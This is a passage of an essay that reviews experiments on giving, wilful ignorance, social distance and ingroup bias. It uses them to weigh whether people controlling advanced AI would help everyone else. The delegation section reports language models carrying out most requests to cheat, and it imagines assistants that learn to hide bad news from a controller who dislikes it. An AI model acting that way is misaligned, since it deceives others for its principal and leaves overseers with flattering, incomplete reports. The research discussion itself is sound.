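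A nearly constant share fits fixed-share giving much better than satiable preferences, under which the share should rise as the sum grows. But the typical large stake in these dictator games was only $20, which is too little to satisfy anyone's own wants. In a study in Bangladesh, people who could give from 100 days' wages gave a much smaller share than people with one day's wages. When participants could take money from the other person instead, the size of the sum made no clear difference. Each comparison had only 45 participants. In most of these studies the recipient still got more money from a richer giver, and the hopeful argument depends on the amount rising, not the share.

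In *Giving according to GARP* (2021), Catherine Eckel reviews Andreoni and Miller's work and concludes that gifts respond to price and to the giver's means much as purchases do. Real donors follow this pattern less closely. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Dean Karlan and John List sent fundraising letters to about 50,000 past donors. Some letters promised that another donor would match each gift. Offering a match raised the money received per letter by 19%, but offering three dollars for each dollar given raised no more than offering one, even though it halved the price of giving.

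Information about results has a similarly weak effect. Karlan and Daniel Wood, in *The Effect of Effectiveness* (2017), added scientific evidence of a charity's success to its letters. Average giving didn't change, because past donors of large sums gave more and past donors of small sums gave less. Lucius Caviola and colleagues found in *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (2020) that ordinary people thought the best charities for the global poor did about 1.5 times as much good per dollar as the average one, while experts said about 100 times. Correcting people's beliefs led them to choose better charities, which is different from giving more. These findings support Forethought's view that donors settle on a sum or a percentage and stick to it.

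### The low-cost hypothesis

The best-known theory in favour of premise 3 is the low-cost hypothesis of the sociologists Andreas Diekmann and Peter Preisendörfer, which holds that attitudes shape behaviour mainly when acting on them takes little money or effort. They tested it on German survey data in *Green and Greenback* (2003). People who cared about the environment were more likely to recycle and to shop accordingly, but their concern had much less influence on whether they drove or how they heated their homes. In an online experiment with real money, Mike Farjam and colleagues (2019) also found that environmental attitudes predicted behaviour only when the cost was low.

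Gordon Tullock had applied similar reasoning to politics in *The Charity of the Uncharitable* (1971). Suppose a tax to help the poor would cost a voter $1,000, and the chance that his vote decides the result is 1 in 100,000. Voting for the tax then costs him one cent on average. He can feel generous for a cent, even if he would never give $1,000 voluntarily. If enough people vote for the tax, it passes and they all pay.

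Experiments disagree on whether people vote more ethically when their votes are less likely to matter, as Tullock's theory predicts. Timothy Feddersen and colleagues, in *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (2009), found that they did in laboratory elections. Jean-Robert Tyran, in *Voting When Money and Morals Conflict* (2004), had participants vote on whether they would all give money to charity. The chance of deciding the outcome did not have the predicted effect, and people tended to vote yes if they expected others to. Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad (2014) likewise found that the chance of deciding the outcome did not change how much people's own money swayed their votes on redistribution.

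Even if Tullock was right, his argument favours widely shared power. A voter can support generous policies at little expected cost to himself because his vote almost certainly will not decide the outcome. A sole controller always decides the outcome, so he pays the full cost of his generosity, though his wealth may make that cost easy to bear.

There is also an evolutionary argument for hoping that people will help when they lose little by it. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, imagines foragers who sometimes find far more food than they can use. A forager who shares the excess loses little, and the person he saves may feed him later, so sharing spreads. Vallstrom expects cooperation to increase as people become richer and safer, and thinks that a very advanced society would probably help another that asked, if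 it would lose little by doing so. But the foragers share because they may later need each other's help, and a controller with loyal machines would not need help from anyone.

### Paying to make others worse off

People who enjoy seeing strangers lose are a worse exception to premise 2 than people who feel nothing. Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald tested for such people in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001). Their participants ended up with unequal sums, partly by luck, and could then pay to destroy some of the others' money. Most did, though they gained no money from it. They destroyed more of what richer participants held, and many seemed to care whether the victims deserved their money.

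In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh gave two players the same amount of money, so neither had the excuse of unequal luck. Each could destroy part of the other's money but gained nothing by doing so. When chance could also destroy money, so that victims could not tell whether the other player was responsible, people destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions. They did so much less often when victims could tell.

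Other experiments found much less spite. Andreoni and Miller gave 34 students and their partners fixed numbers of tokens, and let each student set what a token was worth to both people, from zero to ten cents. A student with 10 tokens whose partner had 130 could earn $1 while the partner earned $13, or cut both payments. Students chose the full ten cents 88% of the time. Eight students sometimes chose less, mostly when the partner was far ahead, and only one ever chose zero. When Charness and Rabin offered 36 people a choice between 200 points for themselves and 800 for another person, or nothing for either, all 36 took the unequal payment. But 12% of choosers in the Charness and Grosskopf experiment gave up 25 pesetas to stop the other person from getting 600 more.

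Much of this spite is directed at people who are ahead, which is reassuring because a controller would have nobody ahead of him except perhaps rival controllers. The experiment by Abbink and Sadrieh is more worrying. People became nastier when they could avoid blame, and a controller whom nobody can overrule may not fear blame at all. In most of these experiments only a minority of people were spiteful. Their spite would matter little if millions of people shared power, but a great deal if one of them held it alone.

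### Organ donation

Organ donation is one of the few cases outside the laboratory in which large numbers of people can save a stranger's life while giving up almost nothing. People don't need their organs after death, and signing a register takes a few minutes. According to the US Health Resources and Services Administration, about 90% of American adults support donation, but only about 60% have signed up. Some of the rest hesitate for reasons such as religious doubts, fear that doctors will try less hard to save them, or reluctance to think about death, but many never get round to signing up.

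Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested the effect of this small effort in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). They asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to act to become donors, 42% agreed. When they were donors unless they objected, 82% remained donors, and when they had to choose with neither option filled in, 79% said yes. The gap between 79% and 42% suggests that most people are willing but that having to take a step holds many of them back. These results support premise 2 but count against premise 3, because an obstacle of a few seconds stopped about half of the willing.

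Many countries have therefore made donation the default, but the change has helped patients less than the experiment suggested. Adnan Sharif and colleagues compared 35 rich countries in 2019 and found no significant difference in donation after death between opt-out and opt-in countries. In *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (2024), Mattea Dallacker and colleagues tracked Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales as they switched to opt-out, and found no rise in the rate of donation after death. In most opt-out countries, doctors still consult the family, who may refuse if they do not know what the dead person wanted. Families learn less about those wishes from a person's failure to opt out than from a signature. Transplants also need intensive-care beds, trained staff and someone to approach the family in time, which a default does not provide.

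## Choosing not to know who needs help

In most of the experiments in the last section, choosers could see exactly what each option would pay the other person. A controller of advanced AI would have no list showing how each option affects other people. Premise 4 is that controllers will notice who needs help, which is true only if they can find out and want to.

Wilful ignorance means choosing not to learn how one's action affects others when learning would be easy. A king who heard of a distant famine only when a ship came in lacked information. An official who forgets to open a report about a famine is inattentive. An official who leaves the report shut because he suspects that reading it would oblige him to act is wilfully ignorant. Advanced AI would make most facts easy to get, so a controller could rarely blame a lack of information. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether he was avoiding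 a fact or had just not got round to learning it, because the report would go unread either way.

Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, argues that people have a duty to find things out when doing so is easy and would help them do more good. Many people neglect this duty even when finding out takes one click.

### The free button

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published the standard experiment in 2007. Each chooser picked one of two payments for themselves and a stranger. One group knew that option A paid the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and that option B paid each of them $5. In that group, 74% chose B, which cost them $1 and gave the stranger $4 more.

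Another group could see only their own payments, $6 for A and $5 for B. They knew that the stranger's payments followed one of two versions, each equally likely:

| | Option A: chooser / stranger | Option B: chooser / stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | $6 / $1 | $5 / $5 |
| Version 2 | $6 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

In version 2, option A was best for both people. The chooser could click a button, at no charge, to find out which version he was in.

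Of these choosers, 44% did not click, and 86% of those who did not click took the $6. Among those who clicked and found that they were in version 1, only 25% took it. Of everyone in version 1, whether or not they knew it, 63% chose selfishly, according to *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* (2025). In the group that could see everything, 26% did.

Giving the stranger a dollar cost 25 cents in both groups. Someone who clicks and then picks whichever option pays the stranger $5 earns $5.50 on average. Someone who takes A without looking earns $6, and the stranger gets $3 on average. The first person therefore gives up 50 cents on average to give the stranger $2 more. The models of generosity in earlier sections assume that people care about how much each person ends up with. Spiekermann points out that anyone who gave for that reason would always click.

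Dana and his colleagues concluded that many people in the informed group had chosen B mainly because they disliked looking unfair, either to others or to themselves. Ignorance gave the other group what the researchers called "moral wiggle room". Spiekermann mentions a kinder explanation from his own work with Weiss, that some people may sincerely think fairness requires less of them when they are unsure what their choice will do. The stranger would still get less, even though the person choosing had a clear conscience.

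### How common it is

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the original finding while controlling for other explanations. They used a double-blind procedure, which stops the experimenters from linking choices to people.

Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants avoided easily available information, and altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points. When participants knew the consequences, 55% chose the generous option, according to the researchers' Scientific American article, *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, so the chance to stay ignorant removed more than a quarter of the generous choices.

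*Reluctant altruism* (Vu and Molho, 2025) reports the same pattern among 7,978 people in 20 countries. Generous choices were 20 percentage points less common when people could avoid knowing. Guilt-prone people gave more in every condition, but ignorance also reduced their giving more than it reduced other people's. This is a problem for premise 4, because a controller with a strong conscience would seem the most likely to help, but would also have the most to gain from not finding out who needs it.

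The size of the effect varies a lot. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviewed 14 of the studies and found that between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant, with a median of 44%. Small changes in the design of the screen can shift the rate substantially, and time pressure raises it. Some experiments in Norway and some involving donations found no effect. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* also found none among people who could take bribes, and notes that in some settings taking the largest bribe may not count as a serious wrong. People need an excuse only if they feel they are doing something wrong. A controller who felt he owed strangers nothing would have no reason to avoid the facts about them, and could know who needed help and still not help.

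People also use not knowing as an excuse to be selfish towards those they favour. Robbett, Walsh and Matthews ran the experiment with 1,698 American Democrats and Republicans just before the 2022 midterm elections (*Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, 2024). The selfish option paid the chooser $1.80 and the partner $0.30, while the fair one paid each of them $1.50. When choosers could see both payments, fewer than 20% were selfish towards a member of their own party, compared with 40% towards an opponent. When they had to click to see the partner's payment, about two-thirds did not, whichever party the partner belonged to. Selfish choices rose by 32 percentage points towards members of their own party and by 21 towards opponents, which halved the favouritism.

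### An excuse or the easiest option

*Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017) models why people might value ignorance. Suppose a person judges his own character by what he does. If he takes the $6 knowing that it costs a stranger $4, he learns that he is selfish. If he takes it without finding out, he learns much less, because he can tell himself that he would have been generous if he had known. On this account, ignorance is most useful to people who care a little, since very generous people want to know and completely selfish people don't need an excuse.

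The hopeful argument relies on these mildly caring people to help. If the model is right, their slight concern can instead lead them to avoid finding out whether strangers need help.

Laziness could also explain much of what people do in these experiments, since the button starts unpressed and leaving it alone is easiest. Vu and Molho describe an experiment in which either the generous or the selfish option took effect automatically if participants did not choose in time. A quarter of the participants let the automatic option stand, whichever it was. Vu and Molho also describe work by Zachary Grossman, who found that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to ask not to be told.

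But laziness does not explain everything. Vu and Molho point out that people who chose to look gave more than people who received the information automatically, which suggests that many people look because they want to do right. Grossman and Hua add that participants readily press the button when ignorance would not excuse a selfish choice. Participants who scored as most concerned for others were the most likely to accept the default, even when it was the selfish option.

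Later experiments suggest that self-image explains less wilful ignorance than earlier ones did. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested 6,421 people and added conditions in which ignorance could not protect anyone's image. They found that image mattered, but substantially less than one might have expected. Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, also object to the meta-analysis's interpretation of its results. In the standard design, both options look equally good for the stranger to anyone who does not click, so a bored participant has every reason to take the $6, just like one looking for an excuse.

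To separate these motives, tho Pesch and colleagues had 878 people make three kinds of decision over about ten days. Each person made each kind of decision twice, once with all the payments visible and once with some hidden unless they clicked a free button.

| Decision | Left the button unpressed | Shift in choices when payments were hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Own money or more for a charity | 22.5% | 12.1 points towards the selfish option |
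| A larger total or a fairer split between two charities | 20.4% | 12.5 points towards the larger total |
| More or less for one charity, with the other unaffected | 13.5% | 5.7 points towards giving less |

People avoided information almost as often when none of their own money was at stake, though they then had no need of an excuse to keep it. Among those who had not pressed the button when their own money was at stake, only about 21% matched the pattern of excuse-seeking. They pressed the button in the other two kinds of decision, gave when they could see everything and kept the money when they could avoid looking. A third pressed it in none of the three kinds, which suggests inattention. Another 19% pressed it only in the kind with no trade-off, so they may dislike hard choices. Roughly 18% kept the money whether or not they could see the effect on the charity.

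These shares are approximate because the researchers inferred motives from patterns of choice, and because less generous participants were more likely to drop out. Across the whole sample, 61% gave in both versions of the decision about their own money, 19% kept it in both, and 17% gave only when they could see everything. So most ordinary people did not need an excuse, and those who seemed to use one were moderately generous, as the self-image model predicts.

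The motive matters for premise 4 because an AI assistant could easily tell an inattentive controller which people need help, and could work out a plan for one who dislikes hard choices. Neither would work with a controller who did not want to know, and he might tell the assistant to stop.

### Whether cheaper help reduces ignorance

People have less reason to avoid the facts when acting on them costs little. Grossman and Hua report that participants look at the facts more often when fairness costs them less, which gives some support to the hope that the controllers of advanced AI will help others when helping costs almost nothing.

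*Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, an experiment on climate choices, suggests the opposite, because the chance to avoid information increased selfish choices more when the difference in payments was small. The two findings may be compatible. When giving is expensive, many people refuse openly, so avoiding the facts changes little. When it is cheap, most people would give if they knew the facts, so a person who avoids them is probably withholding a gift he would otherwise have made.

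In the last kind of decision in the table, people could help a charity at no cost to themselves, but about one in seven still did not click to find out which option would help. If a lone controller ignored such decisions, nobody else could make them for him.

Grossman and Hua also describe people who avoid learning what a gift would cost them, so that the cost won't put them off giving. This behaviour is rare in the laboratory, and small changes to the experiment often make it disappear. A controller could do something similar by ordering his AI systems to provide for everyone and never tell him the cost.

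### Avoiding requests

People who can't avoid knowing that others need help can still avoid being asked for it. James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman studied this with charity collectors at the entrances to a shop. When the collectors asked aloud, shoppers gave more, but many also went out of their way to use another door.

Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier found similar behaviour among households in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012). They sent fundraisers door to door and gave some households a flyer beforehand saying when the fundraiser would call. Fewer of these households opened the door. Giving fell by 28% to 42% when the flyer included a "do not disturb" box that people could tick. Most of the lost gifts were under $10, which suggests that social pressure had produced many of the small donations. A controller's near-costless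 help would also be a small gift by his own standards, and he would not have to hear requests for it.

People avoid requests to donate, even on a machine. Vu and Molho describe a study of recycling machines that return the deposit on cans and bottles. When the machines offered the option to donate the deposit to charity instead, people recycled less.

In an experiment by Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006), each participant had $10 to divide with a stranger, but could instead leave with $9. If he left, the stranger would never learn that there had been anything to divide. Leaving is an odd choice for someone who cares only about money, since he could stay and keep all $10. It is also odd for someone who wants to help, since he could stay, keep $9 and give the stranger $1. Vu and Molho report that 40% took the $9 and left. When the stranger would not have learned about the game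 either way, almost nobody left. Those who took the $9 seem to have cared less about what the stranger received than about what he might expect and think of them.

A controller could give less and still meet people's expectations by hiding how rich AI had made him. A modest income for everyone would then look generous. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner that tested for similar behaviour among 701 readers of the German newspaper *Die Welt*. Participants decided how to share either €1,000 or €3,000. When the recipient would not learn the sum, 7.6% of people with €3,000 gave exactly €500, which would look like an equal split of €1,000. When the recipient would learn the sum, 2.6% did. Few people used this trick, but they were ordinary newspaper readers who could hide only €2,000.

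If a controller can neither avoid the facts nor hide his wealth, he can still decide that people don't deserve more. James Konow (2000) had pairs of people stuff ten envelopes each, then arbitrarily credited one person in each pair with more money per envelope. The better-paid people divided their pair's total and kept 59% on average. They then divided money between two strangers in the same positions, with nothing to gain themselves, and many still gave more to the stranger with the higher rate. People who had never divided money with a partner split it equally between the strangers. Apparently the better-paid participants had come to believe that their luck entitled them to more. Controllers of advanced AI would have a much more plausible reason to believe they deserved more, since they would have helped to build it.

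### Handing the decision to an agent

People can also leave the unpleasant part of a decision to somebody else. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one experiment in which people bargained more fairly when they programmed an agent to act for them, but several others in which delegation led to more selfishness and even cheating.

The largest set of experiments on delegating to AI systems concerns cheating. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them a cent for each point that they reported. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had a simple computer program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

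- When they had to state which number to report for each possible roll, about 75% were honest.
- When they chose a set of examples for the program to learn from, about 50% were honest.
- When they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were honest.

Someone who turns the dial towards profit never has to tell the program to lie. He can leave the method to the program and avoid thinking about it.

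In other experiments by Köbis and colleagues, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for another person or for one of four language models. Participants asked people and machines to cheat about equally often when reporting die rolls, and asked machines only slightly more often when reporting taxable income. People carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models carried out about 60% to 95%. Reminders about honesty often had little effect, and adding an explicit prohibition to the end of the participant's request worked best.

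These results bear only indirectly on helping. The participants were cheating for cents, not leaving people in need, and the language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are old by December 2026 standards. Still, both mechanisms would suit a controller who did not want to think about strangers. He could tell his AI systems to make the economy grow as fast as possible without saying what should happen to people in the way. Obedient machines might not warn him about the consequences or refuse to go on, as human officials might.

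Delegation could also make a mildly kind controller more reliable, because a standing order to help would stay in force when he was bored or busy. In the language experiments, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, so not everyone wants to hand over awkward decisions.

We also do not know whether AI systems would avoid uncomfortable facts. *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, a trial registered for 2026, lets AI systems either look at another party's hidden payment or decide without seeing it. An AI system with no self-image to protect might always look, but its controller would still decide what the system did next.

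### What a controller's assistants would tell him

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a growing number of people consulting AI systems when they face decisions or uncertainty. A controller would probably learn most of what he knew about the world from AI assistants, and he would choose their settings.

He could avoid learning who needs help without deciding to. Suppose he asks for a daily briefing on his projects, his rivals and threats to his safety. The number of people without food would never appear in it, even though nobody had hidden it. If he also frowns at bad news, an assistant that learns to please him may bring him less of it. This would work like the box on the fundraiser's flyer, except that he would never have to tick it. He might also escape some blame, since Grossman and Hua cite evidence that people sometimes judge an ignorant decision-maker less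 harshly.

The same assistants could instead estimate who lacks food or medicine in every district, show the controller the figures each morning and send help automatically unless he stops it. The experiments give some reason to think this would work, since far fewer people stayed ignorant when they received information unless they declined it. Vu, who led the meta-analysis, recommends making the ethical option the default and avoiding a heavy moral tone, which can threaten people's view of themselves and lead them to avoid the information. But someone has to choose these settings, and under concentrated control nobody could make the controller keep them. A law requiring him to publish the figures might help while others could still enforce it.

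All of this is inferred from experiments in which people made a few choices about cents or dollars. Nobody has run such a test on people who hold power over millions, and the meta-analysis's 40% is not the probability that a controller would choose not to know. The analogy is weakest for large and obvious facts. If AI took away most people's wages, a controller would almost certainly hear of it, even if he arranged his briefings to avoid the subject. He could more easily avoid learning details, such as which regions his aid had missed, how people fared in his prisons, or whom his new power plants had displaced.

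He might also choose a form of help that required him to notice very little. An equal income for everyone reaches people in need without anyone having to identify them, so premise 4 would matter less if he set one up early. He would still need to find out if payments stopped arriving somewhere, or if some people needed more because they were ill.

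## Which people get helped: social distance and group loyalty

Controllers who know exactly who needs help may still help only some of those people. Premise 5, that the controllers will care about everyone, is false if they care only about people close to them or only about their own group.

Social distance is how remote another person feels to the one deciding whether to help, from close kin to an anonymous stranger. Ingroup bias means treating members of one's own group better than outsiders. Suppose Maria is Portuguese. A Portuguese pensioner she has never met is a stranger but a fellow citizen, while her Brazilian dentist of ten years is an acquaintance but a foreigner. Which of them she would rather help shows whether closeness or nationality matters more to her. Almost everyone on Earth would be a stranger to a controller of advanced AI, and most would also be foreigners.

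### Being watched and knowing who benefits

Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith published the best-known experiments on social distance in the dictator game in 1996. In the strictest version, choosers and recipients sat in separate rooms, and nobody else, including the experimenters, could find out what a chooser had done. *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and Smith, 1999) reports that more than 60% of the choosers kept all the money and none gave away half. In the review of ordinary dictator games that Larney and colleagues cite, only 36% gave nothing.

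The distance in these experiments was between the chooser and the experimenter, not between the chooser and the recipient. The 1996 paper (reprinted in Smith 2009) assumed that isolation changes what people expect in return. People treat others well in daily life partly because others may repay them, and they may carry the habit into a laboratory where nobody can repay them.

Bohnet and Frey challenged this explanation in a comment under the same title, since recipients in the dictator game can't repay or punish anyone. In their own experiments, choosers gave an anonymous recipient about a quarter of the money. They gave about half when they could see the recipient and had heard a few personal details, although the recipient never learned who the chooser was. Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy (2008) found that a smaller cue, the recipient's family name, also increased giving, and Terence Burnham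 (2003) found that a photograph had a similar effect.

If people do much of their ordinary giving to look good to observers, a controller who answers to nobody will give less than the usual dictator-game results suggest. If giving depends on seeing the recipient as a particular person, the controller may help the people he meets but not those he knows only as a statistic.

Publicity does not make everyone generous. For *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017), researchers filmed shoppers in a mall as they divided money with a stranger, and got their permission to post the videos online. Offers were high compared with other experiments, and some people gave away everything, but others kept it all. The paper also describes an experiment by Todd Cherry and colleagues (2002) in which 97% of people kept everything when they had earned a large sum and nobody could identify them.

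### How generosity falls with distance

Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin measured distance from the recipient directly in *Social Discounting* (2006). Participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, with the closest at number 1, then made a series of choices about a person at a given place on the list. *Generalizability is not optional* (Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical series, in which a participant first chooses between $85 for himself and $75 for the other person. The amount for himself then falls in steps of $10. If he takes $75 but not $65, he is willing to forgo about $70 to give that person $75.

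Jones and Rachlin found that the amount people would forgo fell with distance according to a simple formula:

*v* = *V* / (1 + *kN*)

Here *v* is the amount the participant would forgo, *V* is that amount before any discount for distance, and *N* is the other person's place on the list. The constant *k*, which is unrelated to the *k* in the earlier utility functions, measures how fast generosity falls as *N* increases. Jones and Rachlin estimated it at about 0.05. *Social discounting and anti-/pro-sociality*, a meta-analysis with 44 estimates, also supports the formula. Its average corresponds to a *k* of about 0.09 if the paper uses natural logarithms. The table sets *V* at the full $75.

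| Who would receive $75 | Amount forgone if *k* = 0.05 | Amount forgone if *k* = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest person (*N* = 1) | $71 | $69 |
| Close friend (*N* = 5) | $60 | $52 |
| Twentieth-closest person | $37.50 | $27 |
| Hundredth-closest person | $12.50 | $7.50 |

The hundredth-closest person may be somebody the participant hardly knows, yet he would still give up $7.50 or $12.50 for that person to receive $75. The hopeful argument about the controllers of AI requires far less generosity than this, because helping would cost them almost nothing. Generosity also falls more slowly as distance grows, which favors people far down the list. *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses* compares the hyperbolic formula with an exponential one, *v* = *V*e^(−*kN*), which Jones and Rachlin found to fit less well. With *k* at 0.05, the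 exponential formula predicts that the participant would give up only 51 cents for the hundredth person.

Nobody knows how to extend the formula from 100 people to 10 billion. If each stranger had a separate place on the list, a controller would give up $0.00000015 for the last of them to receive $75. He would give up about $30,000 in total for all 10 billion to receive $75 each, which would cost $750 billion. If all strangers instead stood at place 100, he would give up $12.50 for each, or $125 billion in total. People probably don't distinguish much between one stranger and another, so the larger figure may be closer, though people also rarely care ten billion times as much about ten billion strangers as about one.

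A second finding is less favourable to the hopeful argument. In *Proportion offered in the dictator and ultimatum games decreases with amount*, Bechler, Green and Myerson varied the sum to be divided and the social distance to the recipient over a wide range. People offered a smaller share when the sum was larger or the recipient was more distant.

### Whether distance matters everywhere

Tiokhin and colleagues reviewed 43 groups of participants in earlier studies of social discounting and found that 40 were American, university students, or both. They then ran an adapted social discounting experiment with 40 American students, 200 villagers in Bangladesh and 44 in Indonesia. The participants chose between keeping money, or rice in Bangladesh, and giving it to one of the 20 people closest to them outside their household. The amounts were worth half a day's to a full day's wages, and the experimenters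 actually paid out one choice.

The American students gave less to more socially distant people, as in earlier studies. In Bangladesh and Indonesia, social distance made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for need and kinship. People in all three places gave less to those who were better off than themselves. If need matters more than closeness in much of the world, premise 5 looks stronger. However, the analysis covered only people's 20 closest contacts, and the villagers may care much less about foreigners they will never meet.

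Comparisons between richer countries have produced mixed results. Liu, Derrington and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity*, had 51 Chinese and 51 French students divide sums of about 100 yuan or euros with real people from their own lives. The Chinese students gave more to their families than the French students did. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they gave to anyone else, although the Chinese students said strangers felt less distant. The meta-analysis found no link between social discounting and how individualist a country is, but discounting was weaker in countries where people can more easily form new relationships.

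Some of the people a controller could help or harm have not been born yet. Law, Amormino and colleagues surveyed 5,801 students at 35 universities in 12 countries for *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*. Students' concern for future people was more closely related to their social discounting than to their impatience about rewards for themselves. Future people may therefore get little help both because they are strangers and because they live later.

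### Loyalty to a group

People can be more generous to fellow members of an organization than to people who live near them. In a field experiment described in *The Effect of Group Attachment and Social Position on Prosocial Behavior*, participants gave an average of 2.84 units of money to strangers, 3.07 to people from their own village, and 4.07 to fellow members of their farmers' association, 43% more than to strangers.

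*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined 212 experimental results and found that people cooperate more with insiders than with outsiders. The effect is small to medium, at about 0.3 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person would treat an insider better than another randomly chosen person would treat an outsider about 59% of the time. The bias was stronger when both people knew they were in the same group, which suggests that people favour insiders partly because they expect the favour to be returned. A controller who needed nothing from anyone would not have that reason to favour insiders.

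*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports a large test of national loyalty. The researchers gave 18,411 people ten units of money each and let them send any number to a partner. Every unit sent doubled in value, and the partner could do the same. The partner came from the participant's own country, another country, or an unnamed country. People sent more to compatriots than to other partners, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and the difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 countries.

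The money was imaginary in most countries, but real payments made no difference in the three countries where Romano and colleagues tested them. The bias was just as strong when choices were private as when participants expected the researchers to publish them under a pseudonym. It did not vary with the rule of law, religion or the effectiveness of government. Laws and reputation therefore seem unlikely to remove the bias, but it is modest. It ranged from 0.05 standard deviations in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela.

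Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) found a much larger bias in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*. They sorted 1,850 people into teams by how they identified colours, a trivial basis for loyalty, and had the teams compete for a bonus. Each participant then made 58 choices between a selfish option and a generous one. The generous option cost the chooser a small part of his earnings, raised the combined total, and still left him with more than the recipient. The odds of choosing it were 4.57 times higher when the recipient was on the same team. At that ratio, people who helped teammates half the time would help the other team about 18% of the time.

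The competition probably strengthened the bias, but people still treated the two teams differently when helping cost little. The bias was larger among participants who were more generous overall, just as the wilful ignorance described in the last section was common among people who cared. But in over half of the choices, the chooser never looked at the recipient's team. In a final dictator game, people who had asked to know the recipient's team gave outsiders about 10% less, while those who had preferred not to know showed no significant bias. A minority of people who care about group membership may produce much of the effect.

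People treat some outsiders better than others. In *Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations*, Clemens, Orifici and colleagues had 6,182 people divide real money with recipients from each of 25 countries. Participants were kinder to people from countries similar to their own and less kind to people from countries in conflict with their own. Those in rich countries were especially kind to people from poorer ones. According to the Max Planck Institute's *How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict Behavior* (2025), Hannes Rusch and Isabel Thielmann studied football fans, American party supporters and indigenous communities in Ethiopia. They found that how much people disadvantaged another group depended mainly on how serious they thought the conflict with it was.

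Ingroup bias also affects donations to charity. *Factors impacting effective altruism* cites experiments in which people gave more to a charity for children in their own country than to one for children abroad. In another study, people were willing to give about 30% more to flood victims from their own country. Not every group produces loyalty, though. In a mentoring programme studied in *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups*, 68% of participants treated people from their own centre and another centre the same, 16% favoured their own, and 16% favoured the other.

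### How people in 60 countries divide money

A moral universalist gives a stranger's welfare the same weight as that of a friend or compatriot. To measure how common this is, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, surveyed about 64,000 people in 60 countries, mostly by telephone. Respondents imagined having to split $1,000, or a comparable local sum, between two people with the same standard of living. One was an insider, such as a relative, friend, neighbour or member of the same religion or ethnic group, and the other was a random stranger from the same country. In another question, they split the money between a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world.

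People dividing money between an insider and a stranger gave the insider about 63% on average. They split it equally in half of all decisions and gave the insider everything in 15%. Relatives and friends got the most, but people also favoured compatriots over foreigners. About 26% of people split the money equally every time, and 17% gave the stranger a fifth of it or less on average.

Nobody could keep any of the money, so these answers measure how people rank others, not how generous they are. The answers are only weakly related to real behaviour. Within a country, people who divided the money equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave everything to insiders.

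Telling people to assume both recipients were equally good made no significant difference to the insider's share, and asking them to do what they thought morally right lowered it by only 0.6 percentage points. Most people who favour insiders apparently think they should, so an appeal to conscience might do little to change a controller who put his own people first.

Average shares for the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. Differences between countries account for only 8.4% of the variation among individuals, though some of the rest is measurement error. The controller's country would therefore matter less than his individual character. Men gave the more distant person 2.1 points less than women did, and older people gave 1.9 points less than younger ones. Richer people also gave a little less.

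Cappelen and colleagues also found that people who had lived longer under democracy were more universalist, even when comparing people of the same age and country. If democracy widens people's concern for others, concentrated control could narrow it over time, since the controllers' successors would grow up without democracy. This evidence is tentative because the link was statistically significant only after the researchers reversed some answers that they believed people had given the wrong way round.

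### Extra help or harm

An experimenter can test whether people favour insiders or penalise outsiders by adding a recipient whose group participants don't know. If participants treat outsiders the same as this person and insiders better, the bias is extra help for insiders. If they treat outsiders worse than this person, the bias is partly hostility. Balliet and colleagues and Romano and colleagues both concluded that most of the discrimination in their experiments was extra help for insiders.

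If controllers favor their own group without being hostile to outsiders, outsiders would have less reason to fear active cruelty. However, Romano and colleagues warn that their game is not a good test of hostility, since players could send less but had no way to hurt anyone. Being left out could also be as bad as being attacked for someone who depends on a controller for food.

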